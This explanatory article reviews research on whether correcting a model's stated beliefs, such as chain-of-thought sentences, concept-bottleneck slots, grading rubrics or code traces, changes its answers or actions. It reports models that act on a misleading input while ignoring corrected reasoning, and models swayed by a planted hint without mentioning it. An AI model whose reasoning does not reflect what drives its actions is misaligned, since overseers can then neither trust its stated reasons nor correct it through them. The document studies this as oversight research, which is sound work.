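# When correcting a model's stated beliefs changes its actions

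## What does it mean for a corrected belief to change an action?

Before a large language model answers a question or takes an action, it often writes down a claim on which the answer or action should rest. For example, a model that grades chemistry exams fills in a rubric before it gives a mark, and an agent (a model that can run commands, edit files or call other software) reports what it has found on a server before it changes anything there. If such a claim is false, correcting it before the model continues will fix the answer or action only if that answer or action depends at least partly on the claim. Researchers test for this dependence by changing the claim and checking whether the answer or action changes too.

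People already build systems on the assumption that correcting a model's stated beliefs will change its actions. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a doctor who corrects an item on a model's diagnostic checklist and a teacher who adjusts a rubric score. Both expect the final decision to reflect their edit.

### Chains of thought, activations and beliefs

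A model's chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before its answer or action. Each new word depends on the original prompt and everything the model has written so far, including this reasoning.

Weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that training adjusts and that then stay fixed while the model runs. Activations are the numbers the model computes for each prompt. The model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, which a series of layers then transforms. Each layer also moves some information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the final list at the last position determines the probabilities for the next token. A probe is a small separate model, often little more than a weighted sum, that researchers train to predict something from the activations alone, such as whether the sentence in the prompt is true.

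Philosophers disagree about whether anything inside a language model counts as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that an internal representation should meet to some degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use, meaning that the representation helps determine the model's output. They leave open whether any model meets these conditions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, look only at behaviour. They asked a range of models 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases (should this patient have a test for kidney disease, would you take this bet on it), inferred a single number per case from some of the answers, and used that number to predict the others. The predictions ranked answers correctly roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time for the most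 capable models, but weaker models were much less predictable.

That is decent evidence that "belief" can be a useful word for strong models. But a belief in Smolin and Wilder's sense is a summary of behaviour, with no location in the model where an experimenter could overwrite it. Experiments on correction need a specific target, which leaves two narrower notions. A *stated belief* is a claim that the model puts into words or into a named slot, such as one line of a checklist, and that a later answer or action should depend on. A *decoded belief* is a probe's estimate, based on the model's activations, of what the model represents.

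A model's stated beliefs can differ from the beliefs that probes decode. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had models play games with hidden information, such as an opponent's card, and compared what probes recovered about it with what the models reported when asked. The probes were more accurate in four of five tasks. Sobotka and colleagues also warn that a model may not use a decoded belief when it acts, and that such a belief may not match what philosophers mean by the term.

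### Two paths from input to outcome

Let X be the input, M the intermediate claim and Y the outcome. On one path, X → M → Y, an agent reads a log, writes down what the log shows, and acts on what it wrote. Here M is a *mediator*, a variable through which the input affects the outcome. A second path runs directly from X to Y. In a language model this path is always open, because the log is still in the prompt when the agent picks its action, and the action depends on everything in the prompt. A *bypass* occurs when the model reaches the outcome from the input without using the stated claim.

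The effect of a correction is a difference between two probabilities:

P(Y=y* | X, do(M=m*)) − P(Y=y* | X, do(M=m))

Here m is the false claim, m* is the true claim that replaces it, and y* is the outcome that should follow from m*. Sometimes a rule determines y*. For example, Somov and colleagues chose tasks such as adding up rubric items, where each edit implies exactly one right answer. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and means that someone outside the system sets the value of M, as an experimenter assigns a drug.

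Setting M by hand while X stays the same rules out better reading of the log as the explanation for a changed action. If we only compared runs in which the agent happened to write the true sentence with runs in which it wrote the false one, that explanation would remain. An agent that writes the true sentence unprompted has probably read the log better, and that alone could lead it to save the file.

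### A worked example: the backup

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an agent has to free some disk space. It reads a backup log that ends with a success message even though the copy stopped early. The agent writes "The backup is complete" and deletes the original in 90 of 100 runs. An engineer then replaces that sentence with "The backup is not complete", leaves the log unchanged, and lets the agent continue. The agent now deletes the original in 40 of 100 runs. When the engineer also corrects the log to show the failure, the agent deletes the original in 5 of 100 runs.

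Let y* be "the original survives". Correcting the sentence alone raises the probability of y* from 0.10 to 0.60, so the effect of the correction is 0.50. Correcting both the sentence and the log raises it to 0.95, a total gain of 0.85. The remaining 0.35 belongs to the direct path, because the agent was still acting on the misleading log after the sentence was corrected.

But suppose the engineer corrects the log and leaves the false sentence in place, and the agent deletes in 70 runs.

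| Deletions per 100 runs (invented) | False sentence | True sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading log | 90 | 40 |
| Corrected log | 70 | 5 |

Counted in this order, the log accounts for 20 points and the sentence for 65. The total is still 85, but the split changes because the sentence has a larger effect when the log agrees with it. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) illustrates this with a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, which works only in the presence of aspirin. The drug has no direct effect if aspirin is held at its untreated level of zero, but it does have one if aspirin is held at a normal dose. This choice would make no difference in a linear system. Language models are not linear, so "half the effect runs through the reasoning" means little unless we know what else the experimenter held fixed, and at what value. The top row of the table applies to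 someone who can edit the agent's sentence but has no better log to offer.

Pearl also notes that a full accounting of this kind would require testing the same patients twice, with and without treatment, which is rarely feasible. Such repeated testing is routine with language models because, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, each new conversation starts from the same state with no memory of the last. An experimenter can therefore run the same case under every combination of input and claim.

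Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured both effects with multiple-choice questions. They added a hint to each question, saying that a Stanford professor thinks a certain answer is correct, and kept the cases where the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint in its reasoning. To measure the direct effect, they kept the hint in the question but supplied the reasoning the model had written without it. To measure the indirect effect, which runs through the written reasoning, they removed the hint from the question and supplied the reasoning the model had written with it. The indirect effect was larger on two of three datasets for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while the direct effect was larger on two of three for gemma-3-4b-it.

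### Why an experiment needs a neutral edit

Replacing a sentence in a model's reasoning changes what the text claims. It also introduces wording that isn't the model's own and interrupts the flow of the reasoning. The model's action could change because of the new claim or because of the disruption.

The disturbance can be large. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) had another model paraphrase the opening part of a chain of thought while preserving its content, and compared 100 of the paraphrases with the originals by hand. Paraphrasing reduced correct answers more consistently than any of the other six kinds of edit they tried, some of which were deliberately false. They think this happened because paraphrasing removes expressions of doubt. About 15 percent of sentences in unedited reasoning expressed some doubt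 about what came before, compared with 7 or 8 percent in the paraphrased reasoning and its continuation. The models adopted the more assertive style, stopped earlier and made more mistakes.

So the comparison needs a neutral control edit that changes the text in the same way but keeps the claim the same. In the backup example, the engineer could replace "The backup is complete" with "The backup has finished". If the agent then deletes in 84 runs instead of 90 (these numbers are also invented), 6 of the 50 points came from editing the text at all and 44 from changing the claim.

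Edits to activations need the same precaution. In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) overwrite the activations at the positions of the reasoning text with activations from a run that had no reasoning, and record how far the probability of the reference answer falls. As a placebo, they do the same at an equal number of random positions elsewhere. Their index is the reasoning drop minus the placebo drop, divided by the sum of the two, with negative values set to zero. Bypass is one minus the index. An index near zero at a late layer is ambiguous, because the model may already have copied information from the reasoning to other positions at an earlier layer.

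### Four things that can follow an edit

In the backup example, 40 deletions remained after the engineer corrected the sentence. One cannot tell from the count how they came about without also reading what the agent wrote next.

The edit may *propagate*, meaning the later answer or action changes in line with the new claim. For example, the agent reads that the backup is not complete and keeps the original. This shows that the continuation depends on the claim, but not that the claim reflects the computation behind the action (the question of faithfulness).

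The model may ignore the edit, which is called *bypass*. The agent deletes the file based on the log, without commenting on the new sentence.

The model may instead undo the edit by noticing or overriding the new text and returning to its earlier course, which is called *self-repair*. Von Recum and colleagues inserted a made-up rule about multiplying by nine into a model's algebra, and the model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem as given. Self-repair is welcome when the inserted claim is false, but it is a failure when the inserted claim is a correction. For example, the agent might write that the log does show success after all, then delete the file.

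Finally, an edit may change things it should not. The paraphrases that lowered accuracy are one example. Another would be an agent that keeps the original but also abandons an unrelated clean-up that was safe. When an intervention turns a correct output into a wrong one, this is usually called disruption.

Propagation is the easiest of these to measure. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted errors into single reasoning steps and sorted the continuations into silent bypass (ignoring the error), self-correction and error propagation. Two human annotators independently labelled 500 continuations and agreed in every case on whether the error had propagated. Automatic labelling was much less consistent in separating bypass from self-correction. When Jia and Mu reworded the labelling model's instructions, the share of non-propagating cases it labelled as bypass ranged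 from 4 to 89 percent. The distinction is real enough, since the human annotators, working from one fixed definition, agreed on 97.4 percent of all labels, but published self-correction rates from an automatic judge deserve some suspicion.

### Where the edit goes, and in which direction

An experimenter can make the edit in four places. The tidiest is a *concept slot*, a named field that the model fills in before it decides. In the chemistry-grading task that Somov and colleagues use, the slots are six to eight rubric entries marked true or false, and flipping one changes the score the rubric implies.

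An edit to free-form *reasoning text* can change anything from one digit to the whole passage. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) replaced the reasoning of a model that makes navigation decisions from visual input, but left the visual input, instructions and weights unchanged. The navigation score fell from 72.14 to 11.84 percent, and the model did not fall back on what the visual input showed.

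A third place to intervene is in the model's *activations*. Sobotka and colleagues add a probe's learned direction to the activations of a poker-playing model to push it towards believing that its opponent holds a high card. This kind of intervention, called steering, targets a decoded belief, so M in the formula stands for that decoded belief. Steering is less certain than a text edit to change what it targets, because the probe's direction may be only part of what the model uses.

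The last place is the *weights*. Zaman and Srivastava describe a method that trains a model to unlearn a single reasoning step, then checks whether its answer changes when it responds without any chain of thought. A change to the weights affects every later conversation, whereas an edited sentence affects only the run that contains it.

An edit in any of these places can be a *correction*, which replaces a false intermediate claim with a true one, or a *corruption*, which replaces a true claim with a false one as a test. Corruptions are easier to produce in bulk because the experimenter can start from problems that the model gets right and introduce an error. Jia and Mu kept only questions that their models had answered correctly, and von Recum and colleagues built their mathematics set from 600 problems that all their models could solve.

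When a model has already solved the problem, the direct path from the input leads to the right answer, so a model that bypasses its own reasoning looks robust to corruption. If the model has gone wrong, that path often leads back to the error, and the same bypass makes it look resistant to correction. Somov and colleagues ran both kinds of edit on the same tasks, and their models mostly followed corruptions more reliably than corrections. A propagation rate from a corruption test therefore probably overestimates how often replacing a false sentence with a true one will change what the model does.

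## Does correcting a concept change the prediction when the model is built to use it?

In a *concept bottleneck model*, one network reads the input and fills in a fixed list of named concepts, and a second network predicts the label from that list alone. In principle, the input can affect the prediction only through the concepts, whereas a language model can always act on its input directly, whatever it writes in between. Correcting an intermediate claim should therefore be most likely to change the outcome in a concept bottleneck model.

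### How the bottleneck works

Similar designs for recognising faces and animals date from 2009, but Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave the idea its modern form in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. They take an ordinary image network, resize one layer so that it holds one number per concept, and add a training penalty when those numbers differ from human labels. One of their models, built with a dataset of 36,369 knee x-rays, estimates ten features that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and uses them to grade arthritis severity from 0 to 3. Another, built with 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, estimates 112 yes/no attributes, such as wing colour, and uses them to identify the species.

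The first network, g, predicts a list of concepts from the input, ĉ = g(x). The second, f, predicts the label from that list, ŷ = f(ĉ). To correct concept j, someone replaces ĉⱼ with its true value cⱼ and runs f again. The mediator M is now the whole list ĉ, and there is no longer a direct path from X to Y.

It is essential that f receives only the concepts. Koh and colleagues point out that if a network predicts concepts only as a side task, alongside the label, editing them doesn't change the label. If f also receives the image, the edit has some effect, but the image may still carry the information the edit replaced.

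There are three ways to train the pair. *Independent training* fits the two networks separately: g learns to match the human concept labels, and f learns to predict the outcome from those same human labels. In use, f then receives g's guesses, which it never met in training. *Sequential training* fits g first and trains f on g's guesses, mistakes included. *Joint training* fits both at once by minimising

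label error + λ × concept error

where λ sets the price of departing from the human concept labels. A very large λ gives much the same result as sequential training. With λ close to zero, training puts into the slots whatever helps f, and the names on them stop meaning much.

### Inserting the true values

Koh and colleagues simulated an expert by copying the true concept values from the dataset into the model, a few at a time. On the x-rays, the typical error (root mean square, on the 0–3 scale) started a little above 0.4 and fell to about 0.3 after they replaced just two of the ten concepts. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays, since an ordinary network without one had an error of 0.441.

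The independently trained model did slightly worse than the others before any correction and best once all ten concepts were set to their true values, which makes sense because its f had learned from true values. Corrections helped less when Koh and colleagues made f a single linear layer, although accuracy beforehand was about the same. They could not explain why.

A large gain on the bird task required several corrections, each covering a group of related attributes such as all the wing colours. Before any correction, the jointly trained model had the lowest error of the three (19.9 percent, against about 24 for the others), but corrections did not improve it. Its f took raw scores instead of probabilities, so Koh and colleagues had to choose a score to represent "true". A version that used probabilities responded better to corrections but had a higher error before them, at 22.4 percent.

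Inserting the true concepts slightly raised the error of one x-ray model, a joint model with λ = 0.01 that was trained almost entirely to get the grade right. Koh and colleagues attributed this to concept values that did not align well with the real concepts.

### How a true value can do harm

Later researchers have a more specific explanation, *leakage*. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) say leakage occurs when concept values encode information about the input beyond what the concepts are supposed to mean.

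As an invented example, suppose a joint model has a single slot, "bone spur", and that knees of grade 2 and 3 have a spur while knees of grade 0 and 1 do not. Nothing in training forces the slot to hold exactly 0 or 1, so g learns to output 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9, depending on how bad the knee looks overall, and f learns to multiply by 10/3.

| True grade | Bone spur? | Value in the slot | Predicted grade | Predicted grade after inserting the true value |
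|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | no | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | yes | 0.6 | 2 | 3.3 |
| 3 | yes | 0.9 | 3 | 3.3 |

Every prediction is right at first, and so is every concept when rounded to yes or no, so a check of concept accuracy would show no errors. Then a radiologist looks at the third knee, sees a spur, and changes the 0.6 to 1. The 0.6 encoded both the presence of a spur and the fact that the knee is moderately bad. Changing it to 1 removes the information about severity, and the prediction jumps from 2 to 3.3. If the radiologist does this for all four knees, the typical error rises from zero to 0.85.

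Some of that damage is unavoidable once the slot holds only a yes or a no. The best single guess for a knee with a spur would be 2.5, which is off by half a grade whether the true grade is 2 or 3. The rest comes from f, which was never given a 1 in training and extrapolates badly.

Leakage is a bypass through the mediator itself. The designers removed the direct path from image to label, but training rebuilt it inside the concept slots, which is easy when there are enough of them. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that a wide concept layer can have random weights and still let a linear f reproduce the original classifier almost exactly. The concept names in such a model don't describe what the slots encode.

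The problem also shows up on medical images. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, corrected concepts in models that classify images of skin disease. With sequential or joint training, the corrections raised the average error, whichever rule they used to choose which concepts to correct. They suspect that the concept list was too short and that leakage may have supplied the missing information.

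### Which concept to correct

An expert with limited time can reduce the error with fewer corrections by starting with the attributes the model is least certain about. On the birds, Shin and colleagues had to correct 43 attributes to halve the error when they chose at random, but only 12 when they started with those whose predicted probability was closest to 0.5. The difference was smaller when they corrected whole groups of attributes. Halving the error then took 11 of the 28 groups when chosen at random and 7 when chosen by uncertainty.

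Uncertainty about a concept is only a rough guide, because f may hardly use that concept. Another of their rules estimates how far the answer would move:

sᵢ = (1 − ĉᵢ) · D(ŷ if cᵢ = 0, ŷ) + ĉᵢ · D(ŷ if cᵢ = 1, ŷ)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The rule tries both values in the slot, measures how much each changes the prediction, and weights the two changes by the probability the model assigns to each value. Among the rules usable in practice, this one did best on the skin images, although its lead over random choice was smaller than the uncertainty rule's lead on the birds. It takes 2k + 2 passes through f for k concepts, which still costs little compared with a dermatologist's time. A rule that picked the most wrong concept first did exceptionally well on every dataset, but it requires the true concept values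 in advance.

Choosing which concepts to correct can't make up for a list that leaves out something the label depends on. When Shin and colleagues corrected every concept, the error on the bird data fell to zero, but the error on the skin data stayed around 29 percent. In artificial data, hiding half the concepts left an error of about 13 percent that no correction could remove.

The perfect score on birds slightly overstates how well the method works. Researchers usually clean the bird labels by majority vote, which gives every photograph of a species the same attributes, so the complete list is almost enough to identify the species. Shin and colleagues give the example of the black tern. Most black terns in the data have black underparts, but a minority have white ones. For a white-bellied black tern, the model gets the species right when the slot is falsely set to "black", and correcting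 the slot can lead it to the wrong species, because f learned from labels that were false for this bird.

### Correcting one concept leaves its neighbours wrong

In an ordinary bottleneck, g computes every concept from the image, and correcting one concept doesn't change the others. Suppose the model has missed that a bird has a yellow breast and a yellow belly. If someone corrects only the breast, the belly stays wrong, although a person would immediately infer that it is yellow too, and f receives a combination that few real birds have.

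Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*, let the correction spread. Their model assigns every combination of image, concepts and label an *energy*, a number that is low when the parts fit together:

E(x, c, y) = E_class(x, y) + λ_c · E_concept(x, c) + λ_g · E_global(c, y)

The three terms score the label against the image, the concepts against the image, and the concepts together with the label. To make a prediction, the model searches for the concepts and label with the lowest total, E. The probability of a combination is proportional to e^(−E). To apply a correction, the model holds the corrected concept fixed and searches again over the label and the other concepts.

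An example with invented numbers, ignoring the label, shows the effect. Suppose the image evidence slightly favours "not yellow" for both parts, so that calling either one yellow adds 0.4 to the energy, and a mismatch between breast and belly adds 2. The four combinations then have energies of 0 (neither yellow), 0.8 (both yellow) and 2.4 (each of the two mismatches), and the belly has a 33 percent chance of being yellow. Fixing the breast as yellow leaves only the combinations with energies of 0.8 and 2.4, so the chance of a yellow belly rises to 83 percent, although nobody has edited the belly's value directly.

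On the real birds, Xu and colleagues' model got all 112 attributes right for 71.3 percent of the images before any correction, against 39.6 percent for the best rival. Its concepts also stayed more accurate at every level of correction. After corrections, however, its label accuracy was lower than that of both a plain bottleneck model and a *concept embedding model*, which represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the other two models' strict bottlenecks, which let a few correct concepts improve the label prediction a lot. That explanation seems right, because E_class scores the label against the image without going through the concepts, so the image can still outweigh the corrected concepts.

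A correction can also carry over to other inputs. A model normally uses a correction only for the image it was made on. In *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2024) store each correction with the model's internal encoding of that image, and apply it again to new images with sufficiently similar encodings. On augmented versions of the bird images, this raised accuracy from 64.8 to 69.1 percent overall, and from 5.0 to 88.7 percent on the images that matched a stored mistake. Retraining the model on the corrections instead gave 74.7 percent overall, but takes far more computation.

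### Newer models, smaller edits

Researchers have since built concept bottlenecks into language models and tested one on medical triage, but most of the evidence still comes from images. Shi and colleagues use CLIP, a popular system for matching pictures with text. Their model scores the picture and each class name on the same list of concepts, then picks the class whose scores best match the picture's. For ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 classes, the list has 4,751 concepts.

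Shi and colleagues used an object detector's labels of which concepts were present in each image. They added a moderate amount to those concepts' scores and left the other scores unchanged. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 81.74 to 87.06 percent. The edit fixed 41.08 percent of the errors and changed 2.67 percent of the predictions that had been correct. As a control, they shuffled which score each concept label pointed to, so that each image got the same number of boosts but in the wrong places. Accuracy was then 81.08 percent. On bird images, the real boosts raised accuracy from 76.46 to 83.16 percent, and the shuffled ones lowered it to 53.54 percent.

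Bigger edits did worse, as Shi and colleagues' ImageNet results show:

| Edit to the concept scores | Accuracy (%) | Errors fixed (%) | Correct predictions lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.74 | – | – |
| Moderate boost | 87.06 | 41.08 | 2.67 |
| Twice that boost | 84.69 | 51.06 | 7.80 |
| Four times that boost | 77.26 | 52.81 | 17.28 |
| Overwrite every score with 0 or 1 | 49.41 | 45.71 | 49.76 |

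The classic test-time procedure, shown in the last row, made about half of the correct predictions wrong. One reason, as in the bone-spur example, is that it discards the size of each score, which f (here, the matching step) relies on. The other is that many of the zeros were false, because the detector had not tested for most concepts in most images. When people checked a sample of the untested concepts that were strongly active, they judged 72.9 percent to be present.

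The headline gain may also come partly from information about the correct class. For training images, Shi and colleagues asked the detector only about concepts that a language model had listed for the image's true class. If they labelled the test images in the same way, every boost also gives the model information about the correct class. One of their side experiments suggests this, because deleting the scores of all concepts the detector had not been asked about, without correcting anything, raised accuracy from 81.91 to 86.46 percent, which is most of the improvement. The shuffled control cannot settle the question, because shuffling removes this information along with the concepts' meaning.

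### Does less leakage make corrections work better?

If leakage is what weakens corrections, a model with less leakage should respond more strongly to both correct and incorrect edits. Two recent papers are relevant here.

Galliamov and colleagues keep a reward for concepts that predict the label, but add a penalty on the mutual information between image and concepts, which measures how much the concept values reveal about the image. On the birds, the penalty cut one leakage score of a jointly trained model from 4.69 to about 2.0. It also made corrections more dependable. Accuracy rose with each extra group of true concepts, whereas without the penalty it fell partway through before recovering. The penalty raised average accuracy over the whole series of corrections from 54.4 percent to about 65 percent.

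Galliamov and colleagues did not test wrong edits as such, but in the closest experiment they replaced some of the concepts with random ones. With 64 concepts replaced, the average fell to 32.1 percent for the ordinary model and to 30.5 and 29.3 percent for the two penalised versions. The penalised models started higher and ended lower, as one would expect if they depended more on their concepts. The mechanism is less clear. The penalty is meant to reduce the mutual information between image and concepts, yet in some cases the ordinary models had less of it than the penalised ones. Galliamov and colleagues argue that the ordinary models compress too much and lose useful information along with the noise.

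Huang, Lai and Yue (2025, revised 2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, examine the internal feature detectors that feed each concept. In their first example, they masked the parts of a hummingbird, a green violetear, that several concepts describe in a photograph. The model's scores for some of those concepts went up, and it still named the species correctly. To address this, they train the feature detectors to form separate groups, then measure whether each group serves one main concept and whether the detectors for a concept are in the same group.

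Huang and colleagues inserted both true and false concept values. As one would hope, their model gained more from true values than a concept embedding model did, and lost more from false ones. But its gain from true values approached but did not match that of a plain bottleneck model, which had lower organisation scores on all three datasets. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the plain model's organisation score was even lower than the concept embedding model's. Better-organised features therefore cannot fully explain how much a model gains from correction. Each curve comes from a single training run, and Huang and colleagues say that the result measures responsiveness and does not directly measure leakage.

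Taken together this is modest support for the link, stronger for right edits than for wrong ones.

### Someone has to know the true concepts

In most of these experiments, the corrections came from the dataset's own labels. Steinmann and colleagues used those labels to simulate human corrections, while Shi and colleagues used a detector. The gains therefore show what happens when the truth about each concept is already known. In practice an overseer would have to supply it, and whether the corrections help overall depends on how often the overseer is right and how many correct predictions the edits make wrong. The x-ray study comes closest to real conditions, because most of its concept labels came from a single radiologist rather than a panel. Koh and colleagues take this as a hint that one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but say that a careful study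 with people would be needed to show this.

Shin and colleagues found that even a common labeling convention can make concept corrections harmful. Under this convention, an attribute that is not visible in a photograph is entered as 0, the same value as "no". They applied it to bird images on which the model had already predicted every concept correctly, so nothing needed fixing. The error kept rising as they "corrected" more concepts, and ended at more than seven times its starting level.

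## Will a language model follow a corrected checklist, rubric or trace?

A language model that fills in a checklist before it decides resembles a concept bottleneck, with the checklist entries as the concepts, except that the model can also use the input directly when it decides. Somov and colleagues measured how often editing the checklist still changes the answer.

Such a test requires knowing what the model should say after the edit. If a doctor changes one line in a list of symptoms, two competent colleagues may disagree about whether the diagnosis should change too. Somov and colleagues avoid this problem because, in all four of their tasks, a fixed rule determines the answer from the intermediate result.

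### The four tasks

| Task (dataset) | What the model reads | What it writes first | Rule that gives the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry exams (RiceChem) | A question and a student's answer | A rubric, each item marked true or false | Count the true items |
| Fact-checking (AVeriTeC) | A claim, with questions and evidence about it | A yes or no for each question | A fixed function returns "supported" or "refuted" |
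| Checking a statement against a table (TabFact) | The table and the statement | A query in a small formal language | Run the query |
| Code tracing (CRUXEval) | A short Python function and its input | The value of each variable, line by line | Work out the return value from the trace |

The twelve models were all open and ranged in size from 1.7 billion weights (Qwen-3 1.7B) to 235 billion (Qwen3-235B-A22B). Somov and colleagues switched off the Qwen-3 models' built-in reasoning, which otherwise lets them write a long chain of thought before they respond.

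The model first wrote its own intermediate structure and answer. It then started a fresh run with the same input, but this time its response already contained an edited structure followed by a phrase such as "Final grade (0-8):". The model could add only the answer, so it had to count eight entries without writing anything down and could not object to the edit. The fresh run didn't include its first answer, so any return to that answer must come from the input and the weights.

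Somov and colleagues corrupted the model's correct structures with a small change, such as flipping one rubric entry, and replaced its incorrect ones with the reference versions from the dataset.

### A rubric worked through

One exam question asks why it takes more energy to remove each further electron from silicon, and why the fifth takes so much more than the fourth. The rubric has eight items. In the original dataset, as *Automated Long Answer Grading with RiceChem Dataset* (2024) explains, each item has its own point value and the score is the sum for the items the student met. Somov and colleagues' prompt also mentions weights, but its rule gives every item a weight of one:

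grade = 1·m₁ + 1·m₂ + … + 1·m₈

Here mⱼ is 1 if item j is true and 0 if it is false. For one student, Qwen-3 8B marked seven items true, matching the reference rubric, and gave a grade of 7. Somov and colleagues then changed "correctly explains relationship of potential energy to ionization energy" from true to false. The model answered 6, the number of items still marked true. With the dataset's original weights, the same change would have lowered the score by that item's weight.

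They use two measures to score such cases. Let m̂ be the structure the model wrote, ŷ its answer, m* the edited structure, ŷ* the answer after the edit, and C the fixed rule.

F_ID = share of cases where ŷ = C(m̂)

F_Strong = share of cases where ŷ = C(m̂) and also ŷ* = C(m*)

F_ID measures whether the model's original answer agrees with its own structure. F_Strong also requires the new answer to agree with the edited structure. The silicon case passes both, since the original answer of 7 matched the first rubric and the new answer of 6 matched the second.

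In their second example, the model gave a weaker student a grade of 6. Somov and colleagues describe the model's rubric as supporting that grade, but the printed rubric has only four true items. The reference rubric has two, and when they inserted it, the model correctly answered 2. An overseer would be happy with that correction, but it still fails F_Strong because the model's first answer did not match its own rubric.

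### How often the answer followed the edit

On rubrics, fact-checking and code tracing, F_Strong was on average about 0.18 to 0.23 lower than F_ID. The difference was smaller on tables, mostly because agreement was low to begin with. Qwen-3 8B's verdict matched its own query in only 28 percent of cases. It matched the edited query in 49 percent, perhaps because many of the model's own queries were malformed.

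The gap between the two measures overstates how much the models resisted edits. Suppose a model counts both its own and edited rubrics correctly 80 percent of the time, and its errors are random. F_ID is then 0.80, but F_Strong is 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64, a gap of 16 points even though the model treats both kinds of rubric alike.

Somov and colleagues also report a fairer comparison for F_ID: the share of answers that match the structure after the edit, regardless of what happened before it. On rubrics, the average over the twelve models falls only from 0.63 to 0.58, so most of the gap there comes from unreliable counting. On fact-checking, it falls from 0.70 to 0.55, which is harder to attribute to random slips.

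### Why a better model can follow edits less

Code tracing shows the largest drops. Qwen-3 32B fell from an F_ID of 0.66 to an F_Strong of 0.24, so nearly two thirds of the cases that agreed before the edit failed after it. Qwen3-235B-A22B, the largest model and the most accurate on this task, fell from 0.74 to 0.15.

A toy function from the paper's appendix, which adds 1 to its input and doubles the result, shows how this can happen. For an input of 3, the trace gives y = 4 and the answer is 8. If someone changes the trace to y = 7, the answer it implies is 14. But the function and the input are still in the prompt, so a model that can run the function without the trace gets 8 again. This counts as a bypass, although 8 is the code's true output. A weaker model that can't run the function has to rely on the trace, so it scores better on this test.

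Size is only part of the explanation. Llama-3.1 70B lost 17 points on code tracing and Qwen-3 4B lost 32, even though the Llama model was somewhat more accurate on the task. How the Qwen models learned to handle code probably matters too.

The rubric results also fit this account. Even the best models gave the right grade only about 40 percent of the time, so the route from the student's answer to the grade was weak, and on this task the larger models followed edits best. F_Strong on rubrics was 0.17 for Qwen-3 1.7B and 0.75 for Qwen-3 32B.

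Jia and Mu found a similar pattern when they inserted errors into ordinary written reasoning. Gemma-2-9B-IT then gave a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of cases on school arithmetic, 22.3 percent on exam questions from many subjects, and 40.9 percent on a set of harder reasoning puzzles. The kind of error differed between these sets, but difficulty mattered even when the kind was the same. Changed numbers led to wrong answers in 64.5 percent of cases on a harder arithmetic task, about 16 times the rate on school arithmetic.

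### Corruptions work more often than corrections

These models generally followed corruptions more readily than corrections. This seems odd at first, because corrections should be easier to follow. A corrected structure and the original input both support the true answer, while a corrupted structure contradicts the input.

The most likely reason is the direct path, which tends to lead the model back to its own mistake in the cases that receive corrections. Those cases are probably harder too. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), four open models solved fewer than 40 percent of the problems they had got wrong, even when told where the error was. But those models still had to find the right step themselves, which a corrected rubric would have given them.

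Harder cases can't be the whole explanation, because a muddled student answer makes the rubric harder to fill in but doesn't make its eight true or false entries harder to count. The explanation is more plausible for tables, since a complicated statement needs a complicated query, which is harder to run without help. Jia and Mu's results suggest the opposite effect, because if models depend more on the written text when the task is hard, they should follow corrections more often than corruptions. However, Jia and Mu only edited reasoning that had led to a right answer, so they did not test the cases that matter most here, where the reasoning had led to a wrong one.

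The size of the edit may also matter. A corruption can be as small as one flipped entry, while a correction replaces the whole structure and may move the answer a long way, such as from 6 to 2 for the weaker student. A model that gives an answer between the rubric's and its own impression would miss the rubric's answer more often when the edit moves that answer further.

One could separate these explanations by making both edits on the same cases. For each student answer that the model graded wrongly, one would insert the true rubric and record the new grade, then flip one entry of that rubric and record the grade again. If the model follows neither edit, something about the case is causing the failure. If it follows only the second, it matters whether the edited rubric is true. Whatever the cause, the lower rate is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to rely on corrections, because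 only wrong rubrics need correcting.

### Telling the model to follow the edit

The standard prompt doesn't warn the model that someone may have edited the structure, so the model might reasonably treat a contradiction between the rubric and the student's answer as a mistake. Somov and colleagues therefore tried two stronger prompts. One warned that the structure might have been altered and should take priority over the original context. The other called the structure "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" and told the model that it would be judged only on compliance.

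The effect on F_Strong varied widely between models, as a selection shows:

| Model and task | Standard | Stronger | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B, rubrics | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, rubrics | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-3 8B, fact-checking | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Qwen-3 32B, fact-checking | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, rubrics | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, fact-checking | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

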